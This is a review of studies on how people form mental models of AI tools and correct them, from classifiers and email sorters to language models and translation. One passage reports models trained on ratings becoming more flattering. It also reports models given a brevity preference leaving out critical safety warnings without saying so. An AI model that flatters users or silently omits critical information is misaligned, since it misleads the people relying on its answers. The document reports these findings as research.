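If developers already know where a classifier fails, they can tell its users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such a message a behaviour description. It describes how an AI system performs on a particular kind of case, but not why. Examples are that "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", or that it confuses two categories 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and ensuring people can act on them.

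Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers often cannot fix a failure they know about. The extra training data may be expensive or hard to find, and developers report that repairing one failure can cause others.

The study tested behaviour descriptions on 225 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, with 75 doing each of three tasks. In each task, a third of the participants worked without AI, a third saw an AI system's answer for each item, and a third saw the answer together with a behaviour description wherever one applied. Each participant classified 30 items.

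The researchers simulated the AI system here too, although the items were real texts and photographs. They wrote its answers in advance so that they could control how often it was wrong. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73%, although the researchers told participants it was 90%. The descriptions appeared only on the ten items in the weak groups.

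| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy of people with AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a hotel review is genuine or fake | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher than people without AI, but lower than the AI's own 73% |
| Classify a satellite image into one of 10 types | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No different from people without AI |
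| Identify a bird from 10 species | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | Higher than people without AI, and higher than the AI's own 73% |

The descriptions account for less of this than the table might suggest. People with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall in any of the tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without them. Their only significant advantage over that group was on the woodpeckers. Without AI, people could tell the two woodpeckers apart fairly well. People who saw the AI's answers without a description tended to accept them, and did worse than people with no AI. The description removed this harm because people who knew that the AI confused the two species went back to judging for themselves.

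People were about 90% accurate at labelling the satellite images without help. They could easily see when the AI had mislabelled a golf course, so they didn't need a description.

In the hotel review task, people working without AI were right only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. People given the descriptions knew when the AI was probably wrong, but they could not tell a fake review from a genuine one themselves, and their accuracy on the groups of reviews where the AI was weak did not improve significantly. Marvin's users had a button that supplied the right answer. Without one, overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the operator is more likely than the AI to be right.

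But the descriptions could have helped people more than they seem to have, because the review task had only two possible answers. If the AI is right on 20% of the reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right on the other 80%. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer in both weak groups would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without any skill at judging reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions were not actionable enough. A sentence such as "the opposite answer is usually right" might have worked better, but nobody has tested that wording here, and people might find it strange to do the reverse of what an AI system recommends.

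There was no significant benefit with the wrens either. The paper does not establish why, but people may have found the two wrens harder to tell apart than the two woodpeckers.

Cabrera and colleagues also argue, on weak evidence, that descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, since its errors now seemed confined to a few known groups. This is plausible, and would be useful if true, because the AI was right about 95% of those items. But in the bird task, people with and without descriptions did not differ significantly on ordinary items, and the paper reports no significant difference in the other two tasks. Descriptions also had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a user satisfaction survey would probably not show whether the descriptions worked.

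One participant who saw no descriptions worked out a better rule than the researchers had provided, noticing that the AI usually got the general kind of bird right but could get the species wrong. This rule covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers, and a person who knew it would also be alert to mix-ups between pairs of species that nobody had listed.

### Knowing that two aids can disagree

Telling operators that a tool makes errors can have a different effect from telling them where the errors occur. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) asked 80 people recruited online to place food supplies and a generator on a map of a storm-struck city. Two simulated AI agents helped, one with the food and one with the generator, and each was right half the time. Both also combined data on flooding and no-go areas into a summary map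 for the participant.

For half the participants, one agent or the other supplied a wrong map in six of the 12 tasks, so the agents' maps could conflict. For the other half, the maps always matched, but both were wrong in six tasks. Within each half, 20 people received instructions about how the agents processed the information and how this affected the maps, and 20 did not.

When the maps could conflict, people without these instructions scored significantly higher on average than people who had them. People with the instructions decided faster, opened fewer sources of information, agreed with the agents more often and reported less mental effort. They were no better at agreeing with the agents when the agents were right and disagreeing when the agents were wrong. When the maps always matched, the instructions made no significant difference to scores, probably because nobody had a correct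 summary map to consult.

Narayanan and Feigh attribute the informed participants' lower scores to an initial "illusion of understanding". They think these participants were overcoming it, because their scores improved significantly over the 12 tasks while the other group's did not. But the informed group gained about 1.0 point per task and the other group about 0.6, each with a margin of 0.4, and that difference is too small to show that the informed group was catching up. Narayanan and Feigh may be right that the instructions did not lead to blind compliance, but the informed participants checked less, agreed more and scored lower, so the instructions did not obviously benefit them, apart from giving them an easier time.

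Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions, such as "The model confuses these two woodpeckers," identified which cases to examine. In the map study, by contrast, participants learned from the instructions that the agents could be inconsistent, but the errors came in a random order, so they still had to compare the maps every time. The explanation didn't help them predict the errors, and it may have made checking seem less necessary. The study had only 20 people in each group and 12 tasks per person, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

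### Measuring what people think an AI knows

All of these experiments measure people's beliefs indirectly, through their decisions or scores. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the beliefs more directly, and used answers from real language models instead of simulated ones.

Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists and educators use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test. Suppose that person i takes problem set j, and let xᵢⱼ be the number of correct answers. The basic formula is

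xᵢⱼ = f(aᵢ − dⱼ),

where aᵢ is the person's ability, dⱼ is the difficulty of the problem set, and f turns the difference into a score, with some random variation. Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly. But given the scores of many people on many problem sets, a statistical program can work backwards to the values that best explain them. A low score on a set that everyone else found easy suggests low ability, while a low score on a set that everyone failed says little.

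Kelly and colleagues apply the same formula to people's predictions, with xᵢⱼ now the score that participant i expects another person or an AI system to get on set j. From these predictions, they infer the ability that the participant attributes to the AI and how hard the participant thinks each set is for it. This separates "the AI is good at this" from "these questions are easy", which a single question about trust would mix together.

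In January 2023, 203 Mechanical Turk workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds then saw the actual scores. The researchers had picked language models whose accuracy on each topic roughly matched that of the people they replaced.

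Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did, and expected another person to get 0.8 more. Feedback corrected much of this error in the first four to six sets, but after 16 sets participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who had performed equally well.

The researchers also tested whether participants thought of the AI as having one general ability or a separate ability for each topic. They fitted both versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted estimates left out of the fitting. The version with four abilities did slightly better. On average, it gave a probability of about 18% to the estimate a participant made, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for a random guess. So participants did notice that the AI was stronger on some topics than on others, which gave them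 a rough idea of its error boundary.

However, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy on separate topics stayed too close to its average, even after four rounds of feedback on each topic. They expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person, although the real pattern of strengths and weaknesses was similar for both. In the terms used for Marvin, they knew the overall accuracy better than the boundary. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to accept or reject an answer, so they could not measure how many wrong answers people would accept as a result.

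### From Marvin to current AI systems

The language models in that study are long out of date, and current ones would probably answer most of these trivia questions correctly, so people may no longer overestimate them on such a test. But expecting an AI that is good at one task to be good at others could cause more trouble now. In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, a review of research on working with AI, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) describe language models as superhuman at some tasks but prone to brittle and often opaque failures on others. They argue that people misjudge these systems because they borrow mental models from predictable machines or from human colleagues. A colleague who can prove a difficult theorem can nearly always count the items in a list, but an AI system's ability to prove the theorem is weaker evidence that it can count the items.

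By Bansal and colleagues' criteria, the error boundary of a language model should be very hard to learn. Users can type anything, so they have no short list of features to search for a rule that predicts errors. The model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Developers also replace it often, and each replacement may change which inputs it gets wrong. This is an inference from experiments with coloured shapes. Participants in those experiments did not have to deal with answers that were partly right, as translated paragraphs often are, and could not change the classifier's rules, as users of some email sorters can.

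Researchers have also done little to compare different patterns of errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, still describes such comparisons as rare, seven years after the Marvin experiments. The narrower findings probably carry over best to practical use. A bank or hospital that uses a classifier for one well-defined decision works with a limited set of features and keeps records of past cases, so it could look for groups of cases with many errors and tell its staff about them. Before each update, it could also check whether the new version fails on cases where staff have learned to trust the classifier.

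## Correcting a music recommender and an email sorter

Workers could override Marvin's wrong answers, but Marvin would still make the same mistake on the next small circle. Users of many recommenders and filters can also change the tool itself. A listener can skip a live recording, which corrects one recommendation, or tell the service never to play live recordings, which also corrects later ones if the instruction works. Such an instruction moves the tool's error boundary, so it helps users to know where the boundary will move.

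Todd Kulesza, then at Oregon State University, and several colleagues studied this kind of correction, which they called debugging, programmers' term for finding and removing faults. A music service's engineers cannot make these corrections for a listener, because only the listener knows which songs were wrong.

### Fifteen minutes on how a recommender chooses

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair for *Tell Me More?* (2012). A listener starts a station by naming an artist, then adjusts it by rating songs, saying a song is too mellow, or adding guidelines such as a strong preference for garage rock or a ban on music from the 1980s.

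All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how AuPair chooses songs. They learned, for example, that it compares artists by the words people use to describe them, and that rare words count for more. Someone who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies", which fits thousands of artists. Everyone then used AuPair as they liked for five days.

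The researchers tested participants' mental models with six questions, on the first day and again on the last. Each question gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also said how many of the options they could rule out, which served as a measure of confidence from 1 to 4. The score was

Σ (correctness × confidence),

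where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It runs from −24, for someone who is always confident and always wrong, to +24. A confident false belief therefore scores worse than a guess, which seems right for a tool that people adjust according to what they believe.

The group that received the extra tutorial scored higher on both days. Neither group's average changed significantly over five days of use, but the group without the extra tutorial grew more confident that they understood AuPair. Their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, about level with the tutorial group's 5.3. The less informed drivers in Gaspar and colleagues' study had similarly misjudged their own knowledge.

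Better understanding did not clearly produce better radio stations. The tutorial group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and the soundness of people's models at the end did not predict satisfaction or whether they found the effort of steering worthwhile. How much their models improved over the five days was a slightly better predictor. People whose models improved most were more likely to say the effort had been worthwhile, and they spent less time on it. Kulesza and colleagues emphasized this result, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. It accounted for 6% of the variation in satisfaction, which narrowly missed significance.

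The influence could also run the other way, since a listener whose first adjustments succeed has a reason to keep experimenting and learn more. Kulesza and colleagues replied that making more adjustments went with improved understanding only in the tutorial group (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.01 in the other group). With about 30 people in each group, though, two correlations can differ by that much by chance. Satisfaction was also a crude measure, because AuPair's library covered about 5,300 artists and even a skilled user couldn't make it play anyone else.

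Twenty-two of the 30 people in the tutorial group also became more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the other 32. This added confidence could help because people who fear making a tool worse may not correct its mistakes.

### How much of the truth to tell

A researcher gave the AuPair tutorial in person, but most tools have to come with a written explanation. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished the soundness of such an explanation, which is how truthfully each part describes the tool, from its completeness, which is how much of the tool it describes. An explanation is less sound if it presents a complicated calculation as one simple rule, and less complete if it leaves out half the calculation.

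They tested explanations with different combinations of soundness and completeness on 17 people, using a new music recommender. It first found the 15 listeners in a large database whose tastes best matched the participant's, and took artists from them. It then picked songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, which are branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanation showed a sample of the actual trees, and the least sound replaced them with a single test on one feature. The most complete explanations showed all 15 listeners, the recommender's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process. The least complete showed only five listeners and left out the certainty and the chart.

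People given the soundest and most complete explanation got three of the four highest scores for understanding, while most of those given a moderately sound and complete one scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the moderate version to work best, because the fullest might overwhelm people. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People given a sound but incomplete explanation studied the trees closely and still formed some of the worst mental models. People given a complete but oversimplified explanation understood more but distrusted it, and one complained that it kept going back to loudness.

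These results are only suggestive because each version had four or five participants, and the study measured how well people understood the recommender, not how well they could correct it. At some point, every participant thought the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a sheet listing everything it used.

### An email sorter that users can edit

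In their next study, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues let people correct a tool by editing its explanation. In explanatory debugging, the program shows the reasons for each prediction, and the user changes the reasons that are wrong. The explanation should be as sound and complete as possible without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to act on it directly and undo their changes. Every correction should take effect, and the program should show the results, even when they are small.

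The EluciDebug prototype looks like an email program that sorts messages into two folders. When the user selects a message, one panel shows the words that influenced its classification, with stronger evidence in larger type. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with two bars showing how likely the word is to appear in each folder. The user can drag a bar up or down, add a word or remove one. A grey background then marks every message whose predicted folder has just changed.

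The classifier uses a method called naive Bayes. For each folder c, it multiplies the share of filed messages in that folder by the probability of each word in the new message:

score(c) = Pr(c) × Pr(word 1 | c) × Pr(word 2 | c) × …

Dividing a folder's score by the sum of both scores gives the probability that the message belongs there. The method is naive because it treats each word as separate evidence, although words such as "ice" and "rink" tend to occur together.

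To estimate a word's probability in a folder, the classifier counts how often the word appears in the messages already there. It adds a small imaginary count, normally 1, so that a word absent from the folder does not reduce the whole score to zero. EluciDebug applies the user's edits by changing this imaginary count, so dragging a word's bar up has the same effect as if the word had appeared more often in that folder.

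Suppose that the two folders, hockey and baseball, hold equal numbers of messages, and that the classifier has estimated these probabilities:

| Word | Probability in hockey | Probability in baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 8% | 1% |
| pitcher | 1% | 4% |
| game | 2% | 6% |

Detroit has a team in each sport, but the few messages filed so far mention it mostly for hockey. A message about Detroit's baseball team now arrives, containing "Detroit" and "pitcher". Its scores are

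hockey: 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0004

baseball: 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0002

so the probability of hockey is 0.0004 / 0.0006, or 67%, and the message goes to the wrong folder. The user sees "Detroit" in large type and drags its hockey bar down from 8% to 2%. The hockey score falls to 0.0001 and the probability of hockey to 33%, which puts the message in the right folder. (In the real program, this edit would also shift the other words' probabilities slightly.)

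But the same edit makes the classifier misfile a hockey message containing "Detroit" and "game", which it had filed correctly only because of "Detroit". The last column of the table shows the result if the user instead leaves "Detroit" unchanged and raises the baseball bar for "pitcher" from 4% to 12%.

| Message | Correct folder | Probability of hockey at first | After lowering "Detroit" | After raising "pitcher" instead |
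|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Detroit", "pitcher" | Baseball | 67% | 33% | 40% |
| "Detroit", "game" | Hockey | 73% | 40% | 73% |

Either edit corrects the first message's classification, but only the second leaves the hockey message's unchanged. A user who knows only that the first message went to the wrong folder cannot tell which edit to choose. A user who can see the words may realise that "pitcher" is a better sign of baseball than "Detroit" is of hockey. EluciDebug also shows how many messages contain a word, which indicates how many an edit could affect. If the user chooses the wrong edit, the hockey message turns grey and the user can reverse the change with the undo button.

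### Editing words or filing messages

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the sorter as accurate as possible. The sorter started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones about hockey or baseball. Forty people used the full version. The 37 in the control group had no explanations or word list and could correct the sorter only by filing messages themselves.

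The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of messages sorted into a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds.

| | Explanations and word editing | Filing messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Score for understanding the sorter, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Messages filed | 47 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
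| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 if the classifier uses every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Each action by the people who could edit words improved the sorter about twice as much as an action by the control group, who only filed messages. EluciDebug starts with only the ten most informative words, however. When the researchers recalculated the results with all the words in the filed messages (last row), the control group did better because it had supplied almost four times as many examples. So editing words suits someone with few examples or little time, and filing may be better when examples are plentiful and quick to label.

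The editing group scored 52% higher on understanding than the control group, mostly because they could identify words that influenced the sorter despite having no obvious connection to the topic. This may overstate how much they had learned, because during the test they had a word list like the one in the program and the control group did not. Neither group understood the role of folder size. Although the explanation covered it, even the editing group averaged 1.8 points out of 8 on that topic.

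It is also unclear how much people's understanding of the sorter helped them correct it. The editing group had better explanations and better controls, and a person might benefit from the controls without understanding much. Across all 77 people, the correlation between understanding and the sorter's accuracy was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. The experiment shows that the combination of explanations and controls works for people with few examples to give, but it can't separate their effects.

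The package depends on a small classifier. The word list contains everything in a message that can influence the sorter, and changing the weight of "pitcher" has almost no effect on messages without that word. Like the phaser diagram, the explanation shows how the user's controls connect to the user's goal. Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes partly because people could understand it, and left open whether the approach would suit other methods.

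### Correcting a language model in words

Users correct a large language model by writing instructions, rating its answers or saving preferences. It has no short list of weights for them to adjust, and they cannot look up which other answers a correction will change.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 non-programmers build filters for unwanted YouTube comments by labelling examples, writing rules and instructing a language model. Instructing the model generally produced better filters sooner, but those filters often stopped improving within the first five of the 15 minutes allowed. Some participants then pasted in comments the model had misjudged, or wrote instructions that looked like rules.

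An edit may also leave a tool's decisions unchanged. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, asked 16 university students to revise a language model's instructions for moderating comments so that it would allow criticism but remove personal attacks and slurs. Working in a plain editor, the students saved about four versions each and could test them on comments they made up. The researchers then ran the original and final instructions on 20 real comments the students had not used. Four of the 16 students' revisions changed none of the model's decisions on these comments.

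The students also used a second interface, which suggested difficult comments, asked them to say why a decision was wrong, and tested each revision on all the comments they had labelled so far. Every student's revisions in this interface changed at least one decision. The moderator's agreement with the students' own judgements rose to an F1 of 0.69, from 0.56 with the plain editor. The interface also suggested wording, so the study cannot show which feature helped. But the growing set of test comments, much like EluciDebug's grey background, lets users see what an edit has broken even when they couldn't have predicted it.

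The effects of a correction may be hard to predict even when the edit is small. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes experiments in which two small language models rewrote their own instructions after failures. Confining the rewrite to one section of the instructions did not reliably protect the cases that had worked before. It reduced the damage by 0.6 percentage points for one model and increased it by 2.4 points for the other. These experiments had no human participants, but *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reports a related concern among programmers. Those who could request edits in words were unsure whether the model had changed too much or too little, a concern that never came up when they made every edit by hand.

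### Ratings and saved preferences

A rating conveys less than an instruction because it doesn't show what was good or bad about an answer. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people who had rated language models' answers two years earlier compared four models without knowing which was which. They preferred models trained on the ratings to an untuned model and to one given a written profile of them. But the training also made the models more verbose, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in a short test, and Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects. Training on a person's own ratings was only marginally better than training on everyone's, so most of the improvement did not come from learning what that individual wanted.

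With a saved preference, the user says exactly what to change but may not foresee where it will apply. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five language models on 100 everyday questions whose answers had to include critical information. In one, a person with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and needs a warning about carbon monoxide. Adding one saved preference, "Prefers short, simple answers", made every model leave out critical information more often. The share of answers missing critical information rose from 4% to 12% for the least affected model, GPT-6 Luna, and from 16% to 64% for the most affected, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

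Between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A user who had saved the preference would reasonably conclude from the shorter answers that the correction had worked. Short answers did not have to leave this information out, since Gemini once kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer about the generator. Cahyono used two other language models to judge the answers and tested no human users, so the study did not measure how often people would notice the omissions.

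Some users would have little reason to suspect a saved preference. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group believed that a language model's memory lasts only for one conversation. They would start a new chat to get rid of a troublesome instruction, which does not help if the system has saved it.

Cahyono also tried to correct the omissions with another instruction, which told the models never to leave out critical information and to say so if they shortened an answer. In this harder test, the memory described the user as anxious and fond of brevity, and the user also asked for a simple answer. The share of Gemini's answers with unannounced omissions fell from 54% to 5%, but the share lacking something critical fell only from 68% to 58%, so the instruction mostly made Gemini disclose omissions rather than avoid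 them. Having the models list the essential points before they saw the user's profile restored more of the missing information in four of the five.

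## Judging machine translations and AI writing suggestions

Readers of the shortened answers in Cahyono's tests could seldom have seen what was missing. People who use translation tools often have a similar problem because they cannot understand the original. If a French speaker says a race lasted twelve hours and the tool translates this as two hours, the English sentence is fluent and plausible, and only someone who understands the French can see the error.

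People who use a writing assistant are better able to judge its output, since they know the language and can read every suggestion before accepting it. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how well people judge these tools, one with machine translation and the other with writing suggestions. The translation system made its own errors, while the researchers planted mistakes in the writing suggestions.

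### Deciding which sentences to retranslate

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 people online and gave them 16 short passages of spoken French with a machine translation of each sentence. For every sentence, participants could keep the machine translation or ask for a professional one. A separate AI system, rather than the participants, then read the resulting English passage and answered a multiple-choice question about it, so participants could not use general knowledge to make up for a bad translation.

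The researchers used only questions that the answering system got right when it had a professional translation of the whole passage. In 11 passages, a mistake in the machine translation made the system answer wrongly. In the other five, the machine translation was good enough for a correct answer. Participants therefore had to judge whether an error mattered for the question, since a mistranslated stadium name, for example, does no harm if the question is about the score.

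A right answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence retranslated. In a four-sentence passage, each retranslation reduced the score by 3 points, so retranslating all four left nothing. A participant who missed the critical error, causing the system to answer wrongly, lost 6 points.

Suppose a participant is sure about three of the four sentences and suspects the other. Let p be the probability that it contains a critical error. Retranslating it earns 9 points either way, while leaving it earns, on average,

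12(1 − p) − 6p = 12 − 18p points,

so retranslating pays when p is above one in six. A participant who knows that the passage contains one critical error, but has no idea where, can earn very little. Retranslating one sentence at random would lose 2.25 points on average, and the best choice, retranslating three, would gain only 0.75.

Participants averaged 45 points in the game. Keeping every machine translation would have scored 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points, and retranslating everything would have scored zero. With the participants' choices, the answering system was right about 68% of the passages, compared with 31% if they had left the translations alone. So they could tell, though far from perfectly, which sentences were wrong.

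### Who improved, and on which errors

Participants with intermediate or fluent French scored better as the game went on. The intermediate group improved fastest, perhaps because the fluent group did well from the start and had less to learn. Participants with basic French moved further from the best possible score. They tended to retranslate more sentences to avoid the penalty, which used up the reward.

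The comparison between these groups is partly circular. Participants rated their own French, but the researchers then moved some of them up or down according to how closely their ratings of several translations matched an automatic quality score. People who judged translations well were therefore more likely to count as fluent, so the fluent group could be expected to do better in the game. It averaged 57 points, significantly more than the intermediate and basic groups, whose averages were nearly the same at 40.5 and 38.5.

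Han and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Participants improved most on incomplete or unnatural translations, and on errors where the system had misrecognized noisy speech or similar-sounding words. They improved least on rare words and names, but participants with basic or intermediate French had handled these comparatively well from the start.

Errors related to the topic were the hardest. The translation system did worse on sports than on science, and participants knew that every passage would be about one or the other. Han and colleagues suspect that people had trouble recognising the topic unless someone pointed it out. The topic may also have been of little use, since people cannot tell which sentence to retranslate just from knowing that sports passages are risky.

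When asked afterwards how they had recognized errors, participants most often mentioned unnatural, literal translation. This cue works only when incorrect translations also sound awkward. The translations came from Whisper, a 2022 speech system. A newer system could produce more natural English and still make some errors, and people who had learned to rely on awkward phrasing would then be worse at finding them.

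### A transcript or a highlighted error

A third of the participants had no further help, a third saw the system's French transcript of the speech, and a third saw suspected errors highlighted in the English text. The table gives average scores, with the number of participants in brackets.

| Help | Basic French | Intermediate | Fluent | Everyone | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
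| None | 39.6 (5) | 30.0 (5) | 71.0 (5) | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 (4) | 56.7 (6) | 54.2 (5) | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 41.8 (4) | 34.1 (7) | 43.0 (4) | 38.5 | 70.0% |

A transcript can help with diagnosis as well as detection. In the race example, it would read "deux heures" (two hours). A participant with some French could play the recording, hear "douze heures", and realize that the system had confused two similar-sounding numbers. They would then have a reason to listen carefully to the next number. A highlight on "two hours" would show that something was wrong but not why, so it would be less useful for predicting later errors.

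The scores only partly fit this account. Intermediate speakers scored much higher with a transcript than without one, and the difference was statistically significant, but the comparison is between six people and five. Fluent speakers scored lower with a transcript, possibly because they read it instead of listening to the recording. Across all participants, scores were three points higher with a transcript, which is a small difference for groups of 15.

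Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts helped people form better mental models. But they compared scores only while the transcripts were on the screen, not after removing them to see what people had learned. The transcripts may just have made each sentence easier to judge.

With the highlights, people gave the most right answers but earned the lowest scores. They tended to retranslate whatever the software had marked, including sentences that did not need it. The averages imply that they earned about 6.0 points per right answer, compared with 7.8 for people without help. Han and colleagues call this over-reliance. It resembles automation bias, since people followed the highlights without checking whether the error mattered.

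Whether this was a mistake depends on how serious it is to miss an error. If the penalty for a wrong answer had been more than about 16 points instead of 6, the same choices would have put the group with highlights ahead of the group without help. Someone translating a patient's symptoms might reasonably retranslate every marked sentence. But the highlights in the experiment were probably better than those in a real translation app, because the software that produced them had a correct English version to compare against.

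### A lesson on how a writing assistant works

Transcripts gave participants a clue about each sentence. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) instead first taught people how a tool worked, as Kieras and Bovair had done with the phaser panel, and then measured how well they dealt with its mistakes.

The researchers recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and had each write a cover letter for a customer service job. Participants had 15 minutes, or 20 if they asked for more time. Pressing the Tab key showed up to five suggestions for continuing the letter, and participants could insert one, edit it or ignore them all. They could also type an instruction, such as "use positive language", into a separate box.

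GPT-3.5, a language model, wrote the suggestions. The researchers had it rewrite two of every five to include exactly one mistake near the beginning, such as a verb that did not agree with its subject or a word confused with a similar one. They chose these kinds of mistakes because people can easily recognise and fix them.

Before writing, half of the participants, the functional group, watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The structural group watched a nine-minute video with the same material plus an explanation of how the assistant worked. It explained that a language model generates likely continuations of the text, that the program filters these before showing them, and that changing the text or the instruction changes what the model generates. Rismani and colleagues expected the structural group to control the assistant more actively and to accept fewer faulty suggestions.

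The video did teach people some of how the program works. On a short test, 79% of the structural group knew that the program filters the suggestions, compared with 21% of the functional group, and 67% knew that the instruction and the letter go to the same language model, compared with 25%. The groups did not differ significantly on whether suggestions are likely continuations of the last sentence, which three-quarters of the functional group already got right.

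The functional group did better on one statement, however. Everyone in that group rejected the claim that the assistant "does not rely on AI", but five of the 24 people in the structural group got this wrong. The interviews showed that they knew it was an AI system. Rismani and colleagues think the participants misread the negative wording, perhaps because they had just watched the longer video.

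The lesson made no significant difference to how people used the assistant. Both groups asked for suggestions about equally often, accepted and edited similar shares of them, gave similar numbers of instructions and wrote similar amounts themselves. The structural group tended to phrase its instructions more fully, but only in a handful of cases. Two researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups either.

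The two groups' letters did differ in grammar. The researchers ran every letter through Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, and divided the number of suggested corrections by the letter's length. The structural group's letters drew more suggested corrections for their length, with an effect size of d = 0.67, meaning the group averages were about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart. The functional group averaged about five corrections per 300 words, and the effect size implies that the structural group averaged roughly two more.

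| | Functional group | Structural group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, as a share of requests | 65% | 69% | .25 |
| Share of the letter that participants typed themselves | 61% | 58% | .31 |
| Faulty share of accepted suggestions | 14.6% | 22.6% | .084 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | .015 |
| Rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | .022 |

About 40% of randomly picked suggestions would have been faulty, so both groups avoided many of the mistakes. Everyone also noticed that the assistant made mistakes. People differed in how often they accepted faulty suggestions, and some who did corrected them afterwards.

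### How far to believe the grammar result

Rismani and colleagues rightly ask readers to interpret these differences cautiously. The result contradicts their prediction of better grammar in the structural group. They report a one-sided test, which suits a directional prediction, but the difference would also be significant in a two-sided test, at about p = .025.

The researchers compared the faulty suggestions only after seeing the grammar scores, to find out what might have caused those scores. With enough comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, and they did not adjust for this in their exploratory analysis. The difference in ease of use also did not meet the stricter threshold they had set for that group of questions.

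Their pilot study had suggested the opposite. Among its eight participants, 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted were faulty, compared with 11% for the structural group. Eight participants are too few to show much, but the researchers used this difference to decide how many people to recruit for the main study. They planned that study to detect a benefit of about that size, but found signs of harm instead.

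Language background is the most serious problem. Two-thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. This imbalance could be due to chance, but it could still affect the results, because native speakers may make fewer mistakes of their own and notice the assistant's more easily. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = .073). The difference in the faulty share, which was already not significant, became weaker (p = .132). They do not report the same check for the grammar score, although it includes every mistake participants made themselves.

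The differences still pointed in the same direction, so these figures do not show that language background explains the result. But 48 people are too few to conclude that teaching someone how an assistant works makes them worse at using it. The finding that teaching did not help is more credible because it appeared in nearly every measure, though a study of this size could have missed a small benefit.

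### Overtrust, attention and a lesson without the errors

If the difference is real, overtrust may explain it. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it more than they should have. The higher rating for ease of use fits this idea. But the structural group did not accept significantly more suggestions overall or rate the assistant as significantly more useful. Both groups also mostly disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors, with average ratings of 1.7 and 2.1 out of 5. People who trusted the assistant too much would presumably have rated its suggestions higher.

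The researchers also suggest that the structural group paid more attention to what a suggestion meant and less to its spelling and grammar. This is plausible because the video showed examples of how a letter's content affects the suggestions. It would also explain why people accepted more faulty suggestions even though they knew the assistant made mistakes. However, the letters' content was not noticeably better, and the researchers did not measure where participants were looking.

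The content of the lesson may matter more than either of these. Kieras and Bovair argued that structural knowledge helps only if the user can infer from it what to do. The video did not help anyone predict which suggestions would be faulty. No explanation of the language model could have, because the researchers chose those suggestions at random and had them rewritten in a separate step. Both groups had to read every suggestion carefully, so there was no reason to expect the group that knew about the filter to check better.

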